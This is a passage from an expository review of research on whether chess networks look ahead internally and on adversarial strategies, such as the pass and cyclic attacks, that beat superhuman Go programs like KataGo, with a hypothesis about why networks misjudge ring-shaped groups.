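The results therefore show what the network does in some unusually tactical positions, but not how often this happens. In a post about the project, Jenner wrote that the effects were noisy and often small before the team added the filter. He had the impression that the mechanisms were much rarer in random positions, and noted that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

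The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47 percent in the original collection. The effects the team found were generally much weaker in puzzles without such a capture.

### Swapping activations on future squares

For the activation patching, the team altered each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece, and used the tiny network to pick out changes that rules of thumb would miss. They patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move:

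log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives the move.

In layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing the activations for the most influential of the 61 or so remaining squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average. That would reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 37 percent.

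In the early layers, the most important square was the altered one, since the two boards differed nowhere else. In the middle layers it was the third move's landing square, and in the late layers it was the first move's. This is the order one would expect if the network first computed that the rook gives mate on h4 and then used that result to choose the knight move.

The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

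### How information gets back to the first move

The team next looked for the part of the network that carries information from h4 to g6. They patched the attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the head's largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

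Setting that one entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, enough to cut a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. It is remarkable that one entry matters this much when the whole network has about 1.5 million of them. But the effect was large only in a minority of puzzles, and where the opponent's reply landed on a different square, the other 4,095 entries together mattered more. The head may do something else in those positions.

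Another experiment tested whether the network uses the consequences of the third move. The team had found attention heads that follow a particular piece's moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. They left the connection to the rook's present square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not what the rook would attack afterwards.

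The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles used for this test, all of which continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is better evidence of lookahead than patching single squares, because the information has to concern what a rook could do from h4 once it moves there, not just the importance of h4 in the current position.

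### Reading the third move

The team also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square from the network's activations, given the first move. They trained it on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Using the activations after layer 12, the probe was right 92 percent of the time. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right 15 percent of the time, and guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2 percent of the time.

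The trained network had therefore computed something from which the third move is easy to read. But the random copy is a fairly weak comparison, because the probe could still have derived the third move from what the trained network had computed about the present position. The 92 percent also applies only to puzzles that have one clear line and that the network solves.

Together, the probe and the interventions are good evidence that the network looks ahead internally along one line of play, at least in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, and they don't claim to know the algorithm it uses.

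### Patterns that span several moves

A chess player commenting on Jenner's post offered a different explanation. The network might have learned that a knight move to g6 often wins when the black king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would also learn exceptions, such as that the attack fails if a black bishop can move back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would need information about whether the rook can reach h4, so disrupting that information would harm its play even though it never calculates the moves ahead.

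On this view, the difference would show in new positions. A player who looks ahead can see that the bishop blocks the check without having seen that defence before, but a network that relies on patterns would need examples of it in training.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network might learn a rule about blocked rook checks only on h4, on the whole h-file, or anywhere on the board, or a rule that also covers bishop checks. The more general the rule, the more it resembles an algorithm. He thought the network was somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads were at work in many different positions. The critic answered that even a broad pattern is still a pattern, and that looking ahead means being able to follow a line of moves nobody has seen before.

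The critic later tested the network on composed chess problems, which are deliberately unlike positions from real games. From about 194,000 problems, the critic selected 1,895 with ordinary rules and only one winning move, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. If the network chooses the first move of a forced mate by looking ahead to the checkmate, its value output should also show that White is almost certain to win.

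The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. But it estimated White's chance of winning at only about 40 percent in the mates it solved, however long they were, and about 30 percent in those it missed. If White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero, even when the network had picked the winning move. The network also solved long mates more often than short ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a player who calculates.

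This is good evidence that the network rarely follows these problems through to checkmate. It counts strongly against a general, reliable internal search, but much less against the lookahead in Jenner's puzzles. The critic counted a problem as solved if the first move was right, and Jenner suspected that the network had found many of those moves partly by luck. His team had used the tiny network to exclude such cases.

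The two positions also overlap. The critic accepted that lookahead might occasionally help, but thought the network relied mostly on pattern recognition. Jenner found it quite plausible that only a small part of the network's strength comes from lookahead. They still disagreed about how general a mechanism has to be to count as more than pattern recognition, and neither the patching nor the composed problems can settle that.

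### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same network. Both players' moves count, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. Cruz had about 2,200 puzzles of this length.

Probes became less accurate for more distant moves. Accuracy for the seventh move was low but still above that of a probe on a random network. In patching experiments, the fifth move's landing square mattered in most types of puzzle, though by very different amounts. Cruz explains the differences by where three successive moves land:

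| Landing squares | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | weak |

The same order seemed to hold for moves one to three, three to five and five to seven. L12H12 was also involved in the longer lines. In some five-move puzzles, it appeared to carry information directly from the landing square of the fifth move to that of the first move.

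The network reuses this mechanism for later moves, which makes it closer to an algorithm than to a set of memorized patterns. If the network had memorized each combination separately, we would have little reason to expect the same head to respond to the same arrangement of squares at different points in a line. The mechanism is still narrow, since it works best after a sacrifice. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in lines without checkmate.

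Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each with its own follow-up. The network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

This resembles the test that Filan proposed to Jenner. It suggests that the network represents the later moves of both lines at once, which goes beyond lookahead along a single line. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers B's probability will tend to raise A's, even without a comparison. L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately, and two independent calculations combined only in the final probabilities would produce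 the same result.

Cruz concludes that the network considers multiple sequences of moves, but acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence for internal search is therefore suggestive, while the evidence for lookahead along one line is stronger than it was after Jenner's experiments.

### Right answers that the last layers override

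The patching experiments so far used only puzzles where the network assigns the right move a fairly high probability. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek examined puzzles the network gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which removes what the later layers add and reads off the move the network would choose at that point. Applying it to each layer in turn shows how the choice develops.

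Playing strength rose unevenly with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the rating was 993 at layer 5 and only 1,117 at layer 11. It then rose to 1,356 at layer 12, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at the output. The sharp improvement begins at about the depth where L12H12 carries information back to the first move. That may be a coincidence, since the rest of those layers also contributes to it.

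In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. With filters like Jenner's, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Some may be accidents, because a 15-layer network has many chances to hit on the right move. To reduce this risk, the team kept only puzzles where the network gave each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50 percent once the first move had been played.

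They then repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Probes could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved puzzles. In 61.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, removing the single entry in L12H12 had a larger effect than removing all the others. The lookahead was therefore still operating in positions where the network played the wrong move.

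About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the network's own value output gave the player a better chance after the correct move than after the move it chose. The team suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

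To test this, the researchers calculated which change in the activations makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes of the same kind helped far less.

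The steering result is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to these mistakes, but it doesn't show that each recovered move came from lookahead. The same change also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the gain must come from making the network more aggressive in general, which helps because puzzle solutions are often sacrifices. The repeated patching and probing are better evidence that the network had represented the right line, but we can learn little from them about whether it compares several lines.

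When the team ran the search that generates Leela Chess Zero's training data on these puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move, so a bad training target did not cause the mistakes. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to prefer the correct move. The full program still finds that move with enough search, but it takes longer because the last layer favors other moves.

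### Tracing the computation of a newer network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the computation through all of BT4, a newer and stronger network from the same project, without deciding in advance which squares or heads to examine. For each part of each layer, they trained a simpler substitute that expresses the part's output as a combination of 16,384 features. Only 30 features are active on any one square, so researchers can often work out what a feature responds to, such as an enemy knight or a square that a bishop can reach.

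To trace a candidate move, the team switches features off one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the move's probability the most. It then tests which of these affect one another, producing a map of the features that lead to the move.

One of these maps covers the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 that Jenner and colleagues used. While the network was choosing the knight move, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and information from them flowed back to g6. This agrees with the earlier account of the puzzle, although it comes from a different network and method. The map also adds details, such as the network's representation of the black pawn protecting g6.

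The team's most thorough case study provides little evidence about lookahead, because it concerns a mate in one, which requires no later move of the player's own. White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8 percent, below the 35.8 percent it gives another move. When the researchers switched off the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the mate rose to 90.6 percent. Removing the real pawn from the board had almost the same effect. They concluded that the network overvalued its defensive position, which fits what Sandmann and colleagues found about safe play.

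Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's two preferred moves in many positions. On average, the two moves shared only about 13 of their 100 most influential features, and about three when the network was very confident. They describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. Some separation is expected, though, because the network scores each move from that move's start and end squares. Search would also have to follow each first move into its continuations, not just consider several first moves in parallel.

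In a sample of Lichess puzzles, BT4 solved 99.6 percent of mates in one, 89.0 percent of mates in three and 70.7 percent of mates in five. The older network showed the opposite pattern in the composed problems, doing better on longer mates. Limited lookahead would make accuracy fall as mates get longer, but a network that relied on patterns could show the same decline because longer combinations are rarer in training.

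The maps are also incomplete, because the substitute layers only approximate the original ones and Lin and colleagues could not interpret some of the features. On lookahead, they add only a few worked examples that support the earlier findings about a single line of play.

### What carries over to Go

The chess results show that a network can represent future moves and use them within a single pass. A network that plays without search, in chess or Go, may therefore still look ahead. The chess results don't establish whether any particular Go network does, and there are several reasons it might not.

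The chess and Go networks are designed differently. In the chess network, an attention head can carry information from h4 to g6 in a single step. The KataGo network that Wu described in 2019 is a stack of convolutional blocks, so a future move on the other side of the board would need many layers to influence the present one, unless the network could use its pooled information. Ju and colleagues' ladder probes suggest that this difference matters. The difference also makes the experiments harder, because a convolutional network has no single attention weight that researchers can switch off to cut the link between two points.

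Fights in Go can also run longer than the lookahead found in chess networks. In Leela Chess Zero, the evidence for lookahead is strong for the third move and weak by the seventh, which Cruz thinks is near the network's limit. If two Go groups with eight liberties each are in a race to capture, the player who moves first wins on the fifteenth move, about twice as far ahead. A ladder can be four times as long as that race.

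A Go network may still be able to handle such fights. In a simple race, the order in which the players fill the liberties doesn't matter, so a network can calculate who is ahead by counting them. But where no such shortcut exists, lookahead as deep as that found in chess networks would often be too short.

Chess tactics also suit lookahead unusually well. A check leaves the opponent few legal replies, and checkmate gives the line a definite end. In Go, a player whose group is in danger can often play elsewhere, and the game continues after the group dies. Jenner thought chess might favour lookahead more than other domains do.

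Researchers have probed Go networks for things other than lookahead. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) describes probing two Go policy networks for concepts from players' written comments, such as ladders, walls and bad shape. A network could represent all of these concepts without representing any future move.

The chess experiments would be fairly easy to adapt to Go. A KataGo network from early in training could filter out the easy positions, as the tiny chess network did. Life-and-death problems with proven solutions would provide known later moves. Researchers could then patch the network's activations at the points where those moves will be played and see whether it gets worse at choosing the first move. They would have to keep KataGo's ladder inputs the same on both boards, because otherwise they might be measuring the result of a search done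 outside the network.

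## The attacks that beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers can also test a Go network without looking inside it by training an opponent to find positions where it fails. Wang and colleagues did this to KataGo and found two strategies that beat it. In the pass attack, KataGo passes when the rules give its opponent the win. In the cyclic attack, KataGo connects its stones in a huge loop and loses them, although an easy move would have saved them. The pass attack works only if KataGo does little or no search, but the cyclic attack still won most games when KataGo evaluated ten million positions per move.

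### The terms of the contest

The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its only special access was that it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, though not the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least that much access. KataGo's network stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses.

The main target was a 40-block KataGo network, the strongest one with a reliable rating at the time. It predates December 2022, when KataGo's training first included games that start from ring positions. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked player.

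A program could beat KataGo just by being stronger, so a win alone does not reveal a weakness. To rule this out, the team tracked how much computation the attacker needed and checked that it lost to people whom KataGo beats easily.

### Training on games against KataGo

The attacker learned from games against KataGo rather than against itself, as KataGo had. It trained only on its own turns, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its network started from random weights. The network had 6 blocks, so each pass took about one forty-eighth as much computation as a pass through KataGo's.

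A player that moves at random almost never beats a strong program, so it has few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their attacker against earlier KataGo networks first and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. For the cyclic attack, they then raised KataGo's search in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

The attacker also needed a different search. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search picks moves for both sides in the same way, so it soon concentrates on the opponent's best reply, which is a poor prediction of what an opponent with a blind spot will play. Suppose a trap wins (+1) if KataGo ignores it and loses (−1) if KataGo defends, and KataGo's policy network gives the defence a probability of 3 percent. An ordinary search finds the defence and values the trap close to −1. If the search instead uses KataGo's network to predict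 its replies, it values the trap at 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−1) = 0.94.

The attacker's search works in this second way. On its own turns it chooses moves by the usual sum of value and exploration bonus, and on KataGo's turns it samples a move from KataGo's policy network. It averages value estimates only from finished games and from positions where the attacker is to move, which are the only positions its network trains on.

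This is an accurate model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search. The team also built a version that runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. With 600 visits for the attacker and 4,096 for KataGo, this version needs about 2.5 million evaluations per move, so most of the tests used the simpler one. In five games against KataGo at a million visits, the simpler version reached a winning position and then lost. The full-search version found the right move in all five positions, although it had to simulate between 10 and 100,000 visits of KataGo's search.

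### The pass attack

The attacker secures one corner, scatters a few stones elsewhere, and leaves KataGo the rest of the board. By human standards the scattered stones are dead and KataGo is far ahead. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends with a win for the attacker.

The attacker wins because the games use Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, under which players can't remove dead stones by agreement. The version in these games removes dead stones automatically, but only those inside groups that the opponent couldn't capture even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo passes before its groups meet that condition, so the attacker's scattered stones stay on the board and make most of KataGo's territory neutral, while the attacker's corner counts in full.

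The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo's network.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value network always gave it more than a 99.5 percent chance of winning. Its average predicted margin of victory was 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

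Two passes end the game, and the program can then calculate the exact score, so even a small search can reveal the mistake. When KataGo used 8 visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15 percent, though it was 88 percent if the attacker used the more compute-intensive search. At 32 visits or more, the attack no longer worked.

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, because human players would have awarded KataGo the game. Tony Wang replied in online comments that the team had used the rules KataGo was trained on. The team had also switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play. KataGo's policy network therefore did fail at the game it had learned, but the failure concerns when to stop playing and reveals little about how well the network judges fights.

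Much simpler programs could exploit the same weakness in an earlier KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training. Without search, that network lost every game to a program that chose legal moves at random and passed when passing would win. It no longer lost to this program once Wang and colleagues stopped it from passing too early.

They applied the same patch to the main target. The patched KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside permanently safe territory. The pass attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. Against the original, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

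The patch created a new weakness. In a *seki*, a standoff where whichever player moves first loses stones, the right choice is often to pass, which the patch can prevent. One attacker learned to set up such standoffs, but it lost to unpatched KataGo. Another attacker, also trained against the patched version, found a strategy that beat both versions.

### A cyclic attack, move by move

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game, with comments by Kellin Pelrine, a team member and 6-dan amateur. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and an earlier version of the attacker played White with 600.

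1. Moves 1 to 19. White plays poor moves from the start. By move 9 KataGo puts its chance of winning above 90 percent, and a strong human would also consider Black well ahead.
2. Moves 20 to 73. White starts a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards is dead. Elsewhere White mostly stays near the edge, and Black comes to dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong there that it leaves many of White's moves unanswered.
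3. Moves 74 to 188. White uses the "dead" stones to begin an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, White gradually surrounds a black group in the upper left that loops around and connects to itself.
4. Move 189. This is KataGo's last chance to save the ring, and with it a huge lead. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a move that works. KataGo plays elsewhere.
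5. Moves 190 to 298. Black can no longer rescue the ring. White wins by 83.5 points.

White's inner stones are dead only as long as the black stones around them are safe. A small made-up position shows how much can depend on one move. X marks black stones, O marks white stones, and the outer white stones are safe.

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O . O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The black ring has one liberty, the empty point in the middle. If White plays there, White captures all 12 black stones. If Black plays there, Black captures the two white stones inside, which gives the ring two eyes, so it cannot be captured. In the real games the ring is much larger, and whether it will be captured is usually decided several moves before the capture.

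According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to defend.

In some games the estimate swings back and forth first. *Game analysis* follows one in which KataGo played White with 4,096 visits. Its estimated chance of winning was 91 percent on move 248 and below 1 percent on move 250. It was back above 99 percent on move 254, fell below 1 percent on move 266, returned to 99 percent on move 268, and fell again on move 272. Black captured the group on move 273. The players were fighting a ko during these moves, which may account for some of the swings, but the attacker's estimate changed much more slowly.

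### Win rates and costs

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| KataGo's search | Pass patch | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| none | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | no | 50 | 72% |

The win rate clearly falls between 4,096 visits and the two largest searches. But 50 games are too few to show that ten million visits protect KataGo better than one million. The 95 percent intervals overlap, running from about 69 to 91 percent at one million visits and from about 58 to 84 percent at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes a search of a given size somewhat weaker. A search that large takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

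In these matches the attacker predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did no search. The attacker still won most games, so KataGo must often have made the same kind of mistake even with a very large search.

The attacker's training took 2,223 days of V100 GPU time, about 14 percent of what KataGo's network had needed. An earlier version had used 7.6 percent and already won 94 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. Most of the GPU time went to KataGo's searches late in the attacker's training. The attacker trained on about 1 million games, less than 2 percent of KataGo's 57 million.

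Wang and colleagues looked at the attacker's games from different stages of training and found that it came to rely on ring-shaped groups only later. After 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, often surrounded by kos and single stones in atari. Most of those groups were not rings, and the method almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Rings became the attacker's main method at around 270 million steps, and it needed almost 500 million to win consistently against KataGo with search.

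By then it was setting traps that took longer to close. The team measured how many moves separated KataGo's last chance to win from the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games against KataGo at a low search setting and 8.4 in 25 games at ten million visits. A longer delay makes the trap harder for a search to detect. If the network keeps rating the ring as safe, the search has to reach the capture, or come very close to it, before its estimate changes.

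More search corrects many individual mistakes. Pelrine chose ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The team then took five such positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits. Given a billion visits for each, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. These positions come only from games KataGo lost, so they don't show how often a search of that size would fail in general.

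When the attack fails, the attacker usually loses badly, because it has given up most of the board to set the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of sample games, lists eight wins for the attacker at 4,096 visits, by margins of 47.5 to 133.5 points, and two losses, by 155.5 and 231.5. Pelrine also studied ten of the attacker's losses in detail. In four of them, the attacker could have captured the ring but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, though often with moves it might have played anyway to finish a won game.

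The attacker trained on boards of many sizes, but it built rings and won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

### Amateurs against the attacker

The attackers are weak Go players. *Human games*, another page from the project, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass attacker by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also put the cyclic attacker on the public Go server KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

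The attacker was at some disadvantage in these games because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have helped much, since the attacker also does poorly against KataGo networks it was not trained to beat.

### A human learns the attack

Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy without computer help. He placed a group for the program to surround, then surrounded the resulting ring and made the capture certain before the program defended. Throughout, he had to hold enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

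On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and the strongest program available on the server. He lost the other game on points despite capturing the ring. He also beat the program after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. With nine stones, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, received two stones when he won his match against KataGo.

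Pelrine's wins show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on fine details of KataGo's output. He won without seeing the program's move probabilities or evaluations. Gleave and colleagues report that many other Go players have since beaten strong programs in the same way.

### Other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic attacker against two programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero at 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. The attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions must often have been wrong.

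These percentages are low, but a novice-level player should win almost no games against such programs. Wang notes that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the top human would rank among the best 250 in the world. The attacker won its games with ring-shaped groups, so the other programs share the weakness at least partly.

Pelrine's results suggest that the low rates understate how vulnerable Leela Zero is. *Human games* reports that he won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000. He could adapt to Leela Zero's replies, while the attacker kept choosing moves as if it were playing KataGo. Go players have also used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

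### Pointless stones added to a position

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for errors in single positions instead of whole games. They took positions from game records and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that already belonged to one player. They checked whether the program still chose a good move.

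To decide whether a stone is pointless, they compared it with a pass. Let *V*(*s*) be a strong program's estimate of the chance of winning in position *s*, and let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the position after adding stone *a* without changing whose turn it is. The stone counts as meaningless if

|*V*(*s*) − *V*(*F*(*s*, *a*))| ≤ η,

where η is a small threshold. The strong program ran 800 simulations per position. Because the added stones might mislead it too, the researchers also made it consider the best move from the original position.

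An attack succeeded if the program played well in the original position but made a clearly inferior move in the altered one. Attacks that added two stones succeeded over 90 percent of the time against networks without search. For 58 percent of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested, KataGo with 50 simulations per move chose a losing move in an altered position. In one example, it rescued four of its own stones when it could have killed a much larger white group. Amateur players checked a sample of the errors and agreed that 90 percent were obvious.

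Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could bring about these positions. An opponent can't make KataGo play a pointless stone, and one who could dictate KataGo's moves could make it resign. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, so it receives an altered history containing a bad move that the program would probably never have chosen. Lan and colleagues object in turn that the pass attack wins only because nobody removes the dead stones.

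The objection about unreachable positions is a good one when asking whether someone can beat KataGo. It matters less when asking how closely a network approximates the optimal move function, because that function covers every legal situation, however it arose. The added stones show that a network can make mistakes in positions very similar to ones it handles well.

### A best response to AlphaZero

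In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) used nearly the same method as the attacks on KataGo. To estimate exploitability, they trained an opponent against a fixed copy of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. The opponent's search used AlphaZero's own policy network to predict AlphaZero's moves. Even a strong program can have the worst possible exploitability, so they suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to beat it.

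The exploit they describe in Go closely resembles the pass attack. The opponent played until the board was almost full, then won under computer scoring when both sides passed. AlphaZero's value network had rated the position after AlphaZero's pass as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a win, but the pass already had so many search visits that AlphaZero played it anyway.

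Wang and colleagues cite a later version of this work, in which the opponent won 90 percent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits. Their estimates of AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than any human. The cyclic attack beat a program much further above human level.

The method was less successful in chess. The opponent learned to beat an AlphaZero network that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. The later networks may still have had exploitable weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues suspect that their opponent, which started from random weights, never won a game and so had no successes to learn from. The attack on KataGo avoided this problem by training first against weaker versions of the program.

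## Why the networks misjudge ring-shaped groups

KataGo's network rates a large ring as safe until the opponent is about to capture it. In a 2023 online discussion, David Wu, the program's author, suggested that the network counts liberties by a method that works for almost every group but fails when a group loops back to itself. Others blame the training games, or the number of moves between the mistake and the capture.

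### Counting liberties around a loop

Each convolution passes information only one point further, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. The network could therefore count the liberties of a large group by passing partial totals along the stones. At each stone, it would add that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side and pass the sum to the other.

Suppose stones A, B, C and D stand in a line, and each touches one liberty that the others don't, so the group has four. D passes 1 to C, C passes 2 to B, and B passes 3 to A. A adds its own liberty and gets 4. B receives 1 from A and 2 from C, adds its own and also gets 4. The counting stops at the ends of the line because the end stones have no further neighbour. The method also works for branching groups, because a stone at a fork can add the totals from two branches and pass the sum down the third.

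Now suppose D also connects to A, so the stones form a loop. (On a real board, the four letters would be four sections of a large ring.) The totals now pass around the loop without reaching an end, so A's liberty comes back to A and is counted again as if it were new.

| Steps | Count at A, stones in a line | Count at A, stones in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
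| 8 | 4 | 17 |

Both groups have four liberties. In the loop, every step adds two more to the count, one from each direction, so a ring that is nearly out of liberties can look very safe.

To avoid this, the network would have to record which liberties a total already includes, or how far around the loop it has come. Wu thinks this is harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity, which isn't worthwhile if large loops hardly ever occur. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape. These shapes also come up constantly, and the network has to recognize them anyway to count eyes.

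KataGo's inputs complicate this explanation. The program marks every group that has one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count these itself. Wang and colleagues report that these inputs reduced an older problem, in which programs failed to see that an opponent could capture a very large group. A wrong count should therefore do the most harm while a ring still has four or more liberties.

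Yet some of KataGo's mistakes came later than that. In six of 25 games that Wang and colleagues sampled at a low search setting, the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to win. The attacker made two of those three moves, so if the ring was solidly connected, it had at most three liberties left after KataGo's mistake. In that case, the network's inputs included the correct number of liberties, and it still misjudged the position.

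The hypothesis therefore probably has to cover more than liberty counts. The network may build up a broader estimate of a group's safety in the same way, from stone to stone, and that estimate could go wrong around a loop even when the liberty count is available. Wu allowed for this, as he was more than 70 percent confident that convolution and scarce data were the main cause, even if he had some of the details wrong.

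### Cutting the ring

The best evidence that the loop matters comes from positions that Wu edited by hand. He cut the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, and the misjudgement consistently disappeared. The diagrams below illustrate such a cut in part of a black ring (X), with the outer white stones (O) above it and the inside of the ring below.

```
closed         cut

O O O O        O O O O
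X X O O        X X O O
. X X X        . O X X
. . . .        . . . .
```

One stone has changed colour. On the right, the two black parts touch only diagonally, so they no longer connect at this point and the black stones no longer form a loop. The white stones on either side of the cut also touch only diagonally, so the black stones still surround the white group inside.

The result was the same whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the group inside. This helps to answer another participant in the discussion, who doubted that loops could fully explain the errors because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports his view, since the network handles them well until the surrounding stones form a large loop.

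The loop may not have to be complete. In some games that the attacker lost, its target was a ring with one stone missing, and Wang and colleagues think the network probably still treats such a group as a ring. That would make sense, because good players regard two stones as connected if the opponent can't separate them. If the network passes its totals across the gaps between such stones, the totals can also go around an unfinished ring.

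These tests show that the loop triggers the error, but not that the network counts liberties twice. In ordinary games, a large group that encloses a wide area nearly always has two eyes. A network could therefore learn to treat large loops as safe without counting liberties, and cutting the ring would correct that mistake too. A probe could help to decide between these explanations. Researchers would train it to estimate the number of liberties from the network's activations on ordinary groups, then check whether its estimates are too high on rings. Haoxing Du, who studied ladders in Leela Zero, wrote in the same discussion that a group at Redwood Research had looked at a related problem with liberty counting but hadn't got very far.

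When Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another replication of DeepMind's method) on test positions, all three badly misjudged the rings, as KataGo does. All of these programs use convolutional networks and learned from self-play, so we can't tell from these results which of the two causes the error.

### The difference at layer 26

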